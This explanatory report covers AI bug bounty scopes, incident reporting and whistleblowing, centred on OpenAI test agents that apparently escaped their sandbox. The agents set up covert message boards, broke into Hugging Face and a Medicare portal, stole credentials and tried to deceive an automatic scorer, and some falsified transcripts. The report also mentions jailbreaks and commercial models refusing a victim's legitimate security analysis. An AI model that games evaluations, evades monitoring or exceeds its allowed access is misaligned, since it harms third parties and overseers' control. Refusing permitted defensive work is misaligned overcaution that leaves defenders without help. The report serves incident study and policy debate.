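| Anthropic, security | Flaws in infrastructure and code | No maximum in the policy | No jailbreaks, harmful content or hallucinations |
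| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | Selected applicants, under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google, AI | Harmful actions, data leaks, help with phishing, model theft | $20,000; $30,000 with bonuses | No jailbreaks, prompt injections or alignment issues |

Google excludes prompt injections from its bug bounty program, but according to Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it accepts attacks that leak sensitive information or change a victim's account. An attacker might well use a prompt injection to make an AI assistant leak a user's data. Google pays for the damage to the victim, so getting a model to obey the wrong instructions is not enough.

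It is unclear whether OpenAI would pay for a report of the 2023 flaw today. Its security rules exclude the content of a model's answers, but OpenAI says it may reward academic research on the disclosure of training data in "very limited cases". Under its safety bounty, OpenAI can also make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and that it can fix in clear, separate steps. The leak of personal details would probably meet the first condition but would be less likely to meet the second, because the memorised text is part of the model.

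OpenAI extends safe harbour to research on model behaviour even where it pays nothing, which meets part of Longpre and colleagues' second proposal. But as a condition, researchers in its security programme must keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI authorises publication, which it aims to do within 90 days. Nasr and colleagues also allowed 90 days, but they did not make publication depend on OpenAI's consent.

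Anthropic's security policy has a similar tension. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them to wait for its written confirmation before publishing. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Its safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action and doesn't mention account closures, which are enough to stop a researcher's work.

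### Why developers keep the scope narrow

Developers' most common objection is that many AI flaws do no demonstrable damage. Piao and colleagues found eight vendors that gave this reason and seven that described the reported behaviour as expected. Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who performs it. This is a fair reason not to pay for jailbreaks that make a chatbot swear, but it doesn't hold when the answers could help the user hurt other people. OpenAI and Anthropic accept this exception by paying for jailbreaks on biological threats.

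Model safety issues are also hard to repair. OpenAI explains that they do not fit a bounty well because they are not individual bugs that it can fix directly and often require substantial research. A bounty hunter who finds one more wording for a known jailbreak adds little. This is a reason not to pay for such reports, but a developer still needs to know of a weakness that it cannot repair at once, because it can add safeguards around the model or postpone the next release. OpenAI asks for reports of model safety issues through a separate form, and Anthropic takes them by email. Researchers may put less effort into unpaid reports.

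Five vendors in Piao and colleagues' sample excluded flaws that staff could not reliably reproduce. The 2023 case suggests that vendors should ask how often a flaw occurs rather than require identical outputs. The model produced more than 93% of the memorised passages only once, so OpenAI's staff could have repeated the attack and obtained hardly any of the same text. They would still have seen the model copying from its training data far more often than it should. OpenAI's safety bounty already uses a rate, with a 50% threshold for hijacked agents.

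The number of reports is a growing problem because AI tools now let people write plausible but worthless ones in seconds. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty until at least early 2027. It blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to ITPro's *Google pauses open source bug bounty scheme over AI slop submissions* (2026). The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already closed their bounty after receiving many similar submissions, including seven AI-generated reports in one sixteen-hour period. Intel has also suspended its bounty, although Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* notes that the company has not confirmed the cause.

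This is a strong argument against paying for anything that anyone sends in, but a weaker one for excluding safety flaws. Google and curl had this problem with reports about ordinary code, which bounties traditionally cover, so a narrow scope did not prevent it. Asking for better evidence may work better than narrowing the scope. Anthropic requires a working demonstration of every security flaw and may close theoretical reports that an AI wrote, while OpenAI now adds a bonus for high-quality reports. Developers can set the same kind of standard for safety flaws. Anthropic's first bounty for universal jailbreaks, described in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), already accepted only repeatable flaws that drew out many kinds of harmful answer.

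A universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons would be dangerous if misused, which is presumably why developers select applicants and require non-disclosure agreements. But secrecy makes it harder to warn other companies. Anthropic forbids participants in its model safety programme to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without its consent, including those it has already fixed. A participant who suspects that the same technique works on a competitor's model must therefore ask Anthropic before warning the competitor.

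Anthropic is more generous in its security policy, where it promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. It could make the same promise for jailbreaks, perhaps on condition that researchers report them only to the other developer's safety staff. It could also warn the other developer itself, since participants already give it the right to share whatever they submit.

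## Incident reports from those affected: Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the attack and published an account of it four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible. In June, another OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a website for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Australian government apparently didn't notice, and OpenAI told it about the incident twelve weeks later.

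A victim can report an incident to the developer only after noticing the harm and working out whose system caused it. Hugging Face noticed the harm but did not know whom to tell, and the Australian government had nothing to report. OpenAI therefore had to find out for itself that it was involved in both incidents, although Hugging Face's disclosure helped it do so in each case.

### The attack on Hugging Face

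OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a given weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to see what they could do, and meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet and from one another. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, played a smaller part.

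The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, a team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | |
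| 5–7 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal server, repair it and resume testing | |
| 11–13 July | | Agents break in over a weekend; the company detects and stops them |
| 16 July | | Publishes its disclosure without knowing whose agents they were |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | An alert about its own systems leads it to stop the test | |
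| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and contacts the company | Replies that it has already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | Announces that its models carried out the attack | |

Hugging Face caught the attack with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. It then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, and learned what the intruder had entered and which credentials (passwords and access keys) had been taken. Hugging Face could not tell from these records who was behind the attack. In its disclosure, the company wrote that the attacker might be using a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one, and that it had reported the matter to law enforcement.

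According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and a 731-megabyte private dataset, and obtained dozens of keys to outside services. One agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models and datasets.

The agents first extracted internal information from Hugging Face early on 11 July. The last action Hugging Face could recover was on the afternoon of 13 July, according to its later technical account, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The company was therefore exposed for about 58 hours, mostly over a weekend. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

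Some of the danger lasted longer. The agents had stored credentials and other material in a stranger's account on another online service, and OpenAI began removing the publicly accessible files only after the alert of 19 July. Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems, but only OpenAI could shut them down. OpenAI recorded the whole family of research models as shut down by 23 July, but then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July.

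### How OpenAI made the connection

OpenAI started investigating because of the alert of 19 July, which the agents set off by attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Hugging Face's disclosure did not lead OpenAI to suspect itself. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after the weekend at Hugging Face, the company might well have taken longer to find out.

The two companies then made the connection by comparing evidence, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials OpenAI had found, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records, along with the storage account that the agents had used.

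In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This fairly describes the alert but leaves out how much OpenAI needed Hugging Face's answer to understand the activity. Hugging Face needed OpenAI just as much, since four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, no attacker had been publicly identified.

OpenAI could have acted sooner on what its own staff had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. The most telling was an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Responders found that agents in a hacking test were leaving one another messages and using an internal server to reach other parts of the network, but on-call staff still advised that the test could continue.

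A week later the agents overloaded the same server, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the server offline, repaired it and told the software's maker about the vulnerability. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, even though one team had seen an agent using it in May and the June responders had identified it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

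OpenAI had the information but failed to triage it, because nobody put the three observations together and gave them to someone with the authority to stop the tests. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It is now writing rules on which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, how severe each kind is, and who may pause the work. It also says the monitoring it applies to its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but it was not using that monitoring in this test.

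### What the August reports added

Two reports appeared on 26 August, one by OpenAI and the other, written at OpenAI's invitation, by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Hugging Face had already described a large swarm of automated actions, but a victim sees only what happens on its own systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the agents' side of the attack. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over it. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

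The investigators also revised the explanation of the models' motive. In July, OpenAI had said that the models broke in to get the test solutions. Fortune (2026) repeated this explanation after Hugging Face published its technical account, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR and Redwood, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked.

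Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve using the weakness they were supposed to exploit, so they looked for a way to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had found a method that worked for any task. But they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they kept looking for a way to deceive it, and this search led them to Hugging Face. METR understands that OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have submitted their forged answers without attacking anyone.

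This difference affects what a developer should fix. If the agents had only been trying to get the solutions, OpenAI could have reduced the risk by storing the solutions more securely. If METR's account is right, OpenAI also needs to remove impossible tasks from its tests and notice when agents spend days trying to deceive a scorer.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search. The investigators could not question the research model that had led the attack, because OpenAI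 had blocked access to it, and they had no direct access to OpenAI's computer systems.

METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the investigators about $400,000 worth of free model use. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the scope and terms of their work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private version. METR states that, apart from what the report explicitly notes, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. These terms gave the investigators less than the full editorial control that the AI Evaluator Forum asks for.

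The investigators also knew that a severe report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They admit that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. That model had taken part in the attack, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small experiments as far as the investigators could tell. Hugging Face's logs are therefore also valuable as a second record to compare with the developer's own.

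OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, on topics such as the agents' instructions, reasoning and attempts at concealment. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how much the agents had compromised, or how well OpenAI had investigated. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The public therefore has an outside account of why the agents attacked, but must rely mostly on OpenAI to explain why it took so long to notice.

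METR and Redwood came in as outside experts after an incident, so their work cannot show whether an evaluation would have prevented it. An ordinary pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have missed the danger, because the attack was driven by a different model that OpenAI never planned to release. Evaluators working inside the company in June would have had a better chance of noticing it. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and an evaluator who heard this might have asked what else the agents were doing.

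### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case is less conspicuous but in one respect more worrying, because the victim did not warn OpenAI. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | In the Australian government |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | An unreleased model under evaluation opens non-public Medicare statistics | |
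| August | Staff find the access while reviewing past training incidents | |
| 10 September | Sends an e-mail to a publicly available government address | Receives OpenAI's first notice |
| 23 September | | News appears that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has made the breach public |
| 6 October | Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney | |

OpenAI found this incident in its own review, which it was conducting because of the July attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's detection of that attack thus helped to uncover an earlier incident at an unrelated organisation, in June records that might otherwise have gone unchecked.

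OpenAI says the model was searching for answers and reached no personal health records or sensitive data. If so, the direct harm to patients was small. Australia has set up a task force to investigate, but until it reports, the public has to rely on OpenAI's account. The model had also entered several other government websites. For 84 days the government had no reason to look for the weakness that had let the model in, and Kwon's description of the breaches as "not super sophisticated" suggests other people could have exploited it in the meantime.

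From 18 June until some time in August, OpenAI did not know what its model had done. It then knew for at least ten days, and possibly for almost six weeks, before it wrote to the government. This second delay is harder to excuse, because on 28 July, in an update about Hugging Face, OpenAI had promised to keep notifying the owners of affected services directly. It did not help that OpenAI wrote to a general e-mail address. It seems to have had trouble finding the right government contact, as outside researchers often do when they try to reach developers.

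Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay and told Sam Altman of Australia's "extreme concern" (Zimmermann, 2026, *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*). A Senate inquiry led by the Greens then asked Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to appear (Stan, 2026, *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify*). Altman declined to attend the October hearing in Sydney and sent Kwon. Pearlman observes that by sending someone as senior as Kwon, OpenAI signalled that it took the matter seriously, but that Altman would have drawn far more attention.

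Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI's response was "not good enough" and that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". This suggests that OpenAI delayed telling those affected because it wanted to understand the incident better first. He promised that in future OpenAI would notify those affected immediately and keep them updated. The company is also checking its agents' tests as far back as November 2025, and will add monitoring while it trains new models. Kwon said OpenAI would support a legal duty to report such breaches, which some jurisdictions already impose.

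Early reports are often wrong, which is a respectable reason to wait. Within a week of publishing its July account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had to add that its agents had also used four accounts on other services. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such changes are not a failure as long as the company dates them and makes them openly. A short, provisional e-mail in August would have let the Australian government examine its own records while OpenAI examined its logs.

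OpenAI also kept quiet for weeks about a third case, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Earlier in 2026, a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. The company acknowledged the incident on 5 September, after a press investigation, and conceded that more transparency was needed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). On the same day, it promised a framework for reporting incidents with escaped agents, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026).

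OpenAI was fastest where the victim had already gone public. It announced its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after making the connection. This attack was much more serious than the other two, which may partly explain the speed, and three cases are too few to establish a pattern. Even so, a developer that discovers an incident itself can decide when to tell the victim, unless the law sets a deadline, and it has obvious reasons to delay embarrassing news.

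### What public collections of incidents count

Most developers hear of incidents like these from the news, or from public collections built largely on the news. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, usually with links to published articles. Its editors decide whether a case qualifies and group articles about the same event. The OECD's monitor relies more on software, which searches news reports for AI incidents and hazards and sorts them by type.

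One of the monitor's entries, the OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026), reports that ChatGPT stopped working on 19 July for users in several countries and that more than 250 of them complained. The monitor classified the outage as an incident because it disrupted a service that many people use. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD says the monitor's information does not represent its official views.

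That same day, OpenAI's agents were attacking the company's research systems, and one of them had opened the Medicare files a month earlier. No newspaper knew of either event, so a collection based on news could not have listed them. Anyone who used such a collection in July to judge the risks of OpenAI's systems would have found the outage but not the breach of a government website.

Counts of incidents therefore depend on press attention as well as on harm. Suppose chatbots give 100 people dangerous medical advice in one year and newspapers write about five of them. The next year there are 80 victims, but newspapers cover twelve because the subject has become fashionable. A database built from press reports would show incidents more than doubling while the harm fell by a fifth. Famous products also attract more coverage than obscure ones.

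Because the collections group articles by event, the attack on Hugging Face counts once however many journalists write about it. The count still omits events that no journalist hears about. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many people used the system and how often, and the collections lack those figures for most products. They are much more useful as a source of examples. A hospital buying software to transcribe consultations can look up how similar products have failed and test for those failures, even if it cannot learn how common they are.

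### Using incidents that others report

A developer that reads about someone else's incident should ask whether the same thing could happen, or has already happened, in its own systems. After 16 July, any company that ran hacking tests could have searched its logs for traffic to Hugging Face on the weekend in question. OpenAI told the G7 in 2025 that it uses incident reports to identify risks. But when its staff wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, they asked only about the safety of OpenAI's data.

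Twelve days earlier, OpenAI's responders had found agents from a hacking test in control of an internal server. A risk task force that had both pieces of information might have asked Hugging Face a different question and saved up to three days. The connection was harder to see at the time, because Hugging Face had described a hostile attacker and OpenAI had just repaired the server. This is still a good reason to send news of outside incidents to the people who run a developer's tests, as well as to those who protect its data.

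The search that uncovered the Medicare case is a better example to follow. OpenAI searched older records for behaviour similar to that in a known incident. Any developer that has kept detailed logs of its agents' actions could do the same after an incident at a competitor. Such a search can find harm that no victim has noticed, which even the best channel for outside reports cannot do.

The Decoder describes a proposal by METR to make this routine. Developers would systematically log their agents' misbehaviour and investigate the most serious cases in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct these investigations or at least review them. Developers would have plenty of incidents to log, since METR has documented dozens across the major AI companies and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped from their test environments.

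Details also help companies that had no part in the incident. OpenAI's agents had abused a server that ran JFrog's software. OpenAI told JFrog about the weaknesses the agents had found and helped it check the repairs. JFrog needed to know exactly what had failed, so a newspaper story about rogue agents would have been of little use to it. Its other customers benefit from the repairs even if they have never used an AI agent.

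Hugging Face's disclosure also revealed a problem with developers' safeguards. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim studying malicious code from a hacker writing it. Hugging Face had to use an open model on its own computers instead. A developer testing whether its model refuses to help hackers might well have counted those refusals as successes. Hugging Face reported the problem to the companies concerned, and OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives security teams wider use of its models.

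## Whistleblowing channels: OpenAI from 2024 to 2026

Staff at OpenAI saw agents using an unauthorised message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it. An employee whose warning does not reach such leaders can turn to a whistleblowing channel, if the company has one and it seems safe to use. OpenAI is a useful example of both conditions because journalists exposed how it had silenced departing staff, and it later published its channel's rules.

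### The exit agreements of May 2024

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which *vests*, or becomes the employee's own, over time. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees' vested equity conditional on their silence. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, who had seen an agreement that barred former staff for life from criticising the company and from admitting that the agreement existed. Gizmodo reported that some had only a week to sign or forfeit their equity.

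One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and so risked nearly $2 million, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount. (They are advocates as well as analysts. Koch leads the AI Whistleblower Initiative, or AIWI, which campaigns for better channels.)

The threat is documented, and OpenAI did not dispute its wording. Sam Altman wrote that the provision should never have been in any of the company's documents, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about it. What he knew is disputed, because Gizmodo notes that some papers with such provisions reportedly carried his signature and that of Jason Kwon, the strategy chief who later apologised in Sydney. A chief executive may sign corporate papers without reading every clause, but that would not explain why nobody told him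 about the provision.

OpenAI then reversed course. In a memo quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*, it promised former employees that it would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the ban on criticism. It also said it would remove such bans from its standard departure papers. Even if OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, the threat could have kept people quiet. People who have just left a laboratory have fresh knowledge of its risks and no longer need to please a manager, so an agreement that silences them cuts off a particularly useful source of information.

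### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that the law offered little help. Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried the signatories did not involve breaking the law.

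For example, an accountant who reports that her employer is falsifying its books can usually claim protection, because falsifying books is a crime. But if an engineer discovers that a new model behaves well only when it detects a test, and no law forbids releasing such a model, the company may be free to fire her for telling a government agency.

The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

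- to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics through their vested equity
- to set up an anonymous way of reporting risks to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise
- to let staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

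OpenAI had already met part of the second request. In April 2024 it opened an Integrity Line, which lets employees report anonymously at any hour. A week before the letter, it also announced a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its board members, as VentureBeat noted. But the company runs the Integrity Line itself, and the signatories also wanted reports to reach outsiders who understood the technology.

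In June 2024 anonymous whistleblowers filed a separate complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, alleging that OpenAI's agreements were illegal under existing law. The SEC forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible violations to it. According to the Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up the rewards the SEC pays for tips. In a letter of 1 July, quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024), they urged the agency to approve an investigation at once and to review OpenAI's own efforts to comply.

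OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the bans on criticism from its departure process. The whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. The word "illegally" in the headline therefore reflects the whistleblowers' view, not a court's finding. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024), a Republican whose office had received the letter, separately asked Altman on 1 August whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and requested copies of the new agreements.

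### How OpenAI's channel works

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The 2026 version is detailed enough for a reader to trace a report from beginning to end. Suppose a tester believes her manager left a dangerous result out of a safety assessment.

**Who may report.** OpenAI (2026) opens the channel to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to it. In the EU it also protects former employees, job applicants, suppliers and several other groups. The tester needs a reasonable belief that something is wrong, but not proof. She would lose protection only if she reported something she knew to be false or misleading.

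OpenAI's staff may report both *misconduct*, which includes breaches of law and company policy, and *AI safety concerns*, which include any good-faith worry that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. A safety concern need not involve a broken rule, so OpenAI has promised to protect staff in cases that ordinary law does not cover, though a company's promise is harder to enforce than a statute.

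**Anonymity.** OpenAI says it cannot see the technical data that would identify her if she uses the Integrity Line. The compliance team can send her questions through the line, and she can answer without giving her name. Anonymity protects her less if only three people saw the missing result, because her manager may guess who complained.

**Who receives the report.** An employee whose report is about her manager can take it to compliance, human resources, the lawyers or the security investigators instead. If the report alleges misconduct, OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns an investigator, and it may inform the board's Audit Committee. If the report raises a safety concern, compliance staff review it with experts and can escalate it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

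This arrangement works for a complaint about a middle manager but is weaker for one about the chief executive. The policy lists no way for an employee to report directly to the board. The compliance staff, who work for management, decide how far up a safety concern goes.

**Feedback.** OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and, barring exceptional circumstances, to provide an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, it sets no such deadlines and promises only to tell the reporter when the review is over. It warns that some people will remain dissatisfied. The review, which is not a formal investigation, checks whether the right people are deciding with enough information. If they are, the company may close the matter without changing anything.

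**Protection from retaliation.** OpenAI forbids retaliating against someone for a report, whether by dismissal, demotion or subtler penalties such as deliberate isolation. For certain kinds of report, including complaints of retaliation, staff may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask how they are being treated. A manager could avoid this check by waiting longer to retaliate.

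The tester may go to an outside public body at any time without telling OpenAI. Her options include the SEC, Congress and the California attorney general's hotline, but not newspapers or independent evaluators. OpenAI counts unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct. EU law sometimes protects disclosure to the press, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

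### Other developers' channels

Most developers reveal much less. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, surveyed companies for its safety index. According to its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI gave a link to its policy, xAI and Anthropic said they had one but kept it private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. A private policy may still be a good one. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that Anthropic named three reporting channels on its website and gave the institute further details on confidentiality, external reports and retaliation.

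AIWI objects that outsiders cannot assess a secret policy, and says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employer's policy. More than 35 signatories have joined its campaign to have these policies published. The campaign seems to have had some effect. AIWI and a group of experts sent OpenAI's leaders a detailed critique of the 2024 policy, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive among frontier companies. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that Anthropic had already taken similar steps. These are judgements of written policies, and managers can ignore even an excellent policy.

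Shane Jones's case at Microsoft shows that an internal report can reach the right people without satisfying the person who made it. Jones, a software engineering lead, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time. In December 2023 he reported that he could get around the safeguards and produce violent and sexualised pictures. The product ran on OpenAI's model DALL-E 3, so Microsoft told him to report the problem to OpenAI. When he got no answer, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. He says that Microsoft's lawyers then told him to delete the post, which he did.

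Jones wrote to members of Congress in January 2024. That month, OpenAI and Microsoft said they had investigated his technique and that it did not bypass their safety systems. Microsoft also pointed to its internal reporting channels. In March, Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board, asking Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. Within days, CNBC found that Microsoft had started to block some of the prompts he had complained about.

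The companies may have been right about the one technique they addressed in January, since the March changes concerned particular words. But Microsoft had known of Jones's wider concerns for three months, and the timing suggests that publicity led to the changes when his internal report had not. Microsoft also left Jones, its own employee, to pursue the matter with OpenAI. It could have forwarded the report itself and told him OpenAI's reply, which might have kept the dispute inside the two companies.

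### The dismissals of 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues report that she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety in the preceding weeks. OpenAI said that it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her concerns played no part. She denies discriminating against him.

A larger dispute followed on 1 October, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research.

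The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that in September OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers it later dismissed to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of revealing the internal design of its models to an outside safety researcher. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in their chats with him. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* names the outsider as Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote about the Hugging Face investigation. It adds that OpenAI had been looking for the source of a press article about the design of its new model, Astra.

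The two sides disagree on almost everything else. OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information. It told NPR that they did so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni says he never shared company secrets and calls the firing a pretext. Korbak says OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's e-mail. She says she once had access to it for her work and the IT department failed to revoke that access.

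The three had also argued inside OpenAI about the safety of new designs. They feared that some would make models more capable but harder to understand or control. Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, which staff can read for signs of bad intentions. After OpenAI dismissed them, the researchers wrote to its safety leaders, urging the company to preserve this kind of monitoring. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns. OpenAI says it circulated the memo before the three went public.

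Whether OpenAI broke its own policy depends on why it fired the three. The policy protects employees who raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions with colleagues, so OpenAI broke it if it fired them for their opinions. If it fired them for giving secrets to Greenblatt, the policy did not protect them, because he is not a public authority. The disappearing messages don't show which reason is true, since people use them for private conversations as well as to hide leaks. OpenAI could strengthen its case by telling the three in writing what it believes they disclosed, without publishing the secret.

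The dispute bears on whether staff reports can replace outside evaluation, because evaluators also depend on staff. For example, OpenAI's researchers told METR how long agents had been setting up message boards. If employees conclude that talking to evaluators can get them fired, the developer may lose warnings from both staff and evaluators. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to exclude outsiders altogether. Instead, it signed agreements with four assessors in November, though it limits which employees one of them can speak to.

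In April 2024, OpenAI had already dismissed an outspoken researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. These cases are weak evidence of a pattern of retaliation. People who worry about safety are more likely to talk to outside experts, so they may break confidentiality rules more often, and someone dismissed for good reason can still claim retaliation. A court could examine the evidence on both sides, but only if the law gives the employee a claim.

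### What the law protects

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, but only from government employees. Other federal laws protect private-sector employees who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most states, though not New York, protect only reports of illegal acts. Three newer measures deal with AI.

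| | What a protected report may concern | Whom it protects | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A breach of the act, or a danger of catastrophe: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Employees whose work concerns the most serious safety risks | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act with the whistleblower directive | A breach of the AI Act | Staff, former staff, contractors, applicants and others with a work connection | In force; the directive has covered the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
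| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A breach of federal law, a security lapse, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Pending in Congress |

The differences are clearer in the case of a hypothetical OpenAI employee who noticed in June 2026 that test agents were reaching the internet and wanted to warn the government.

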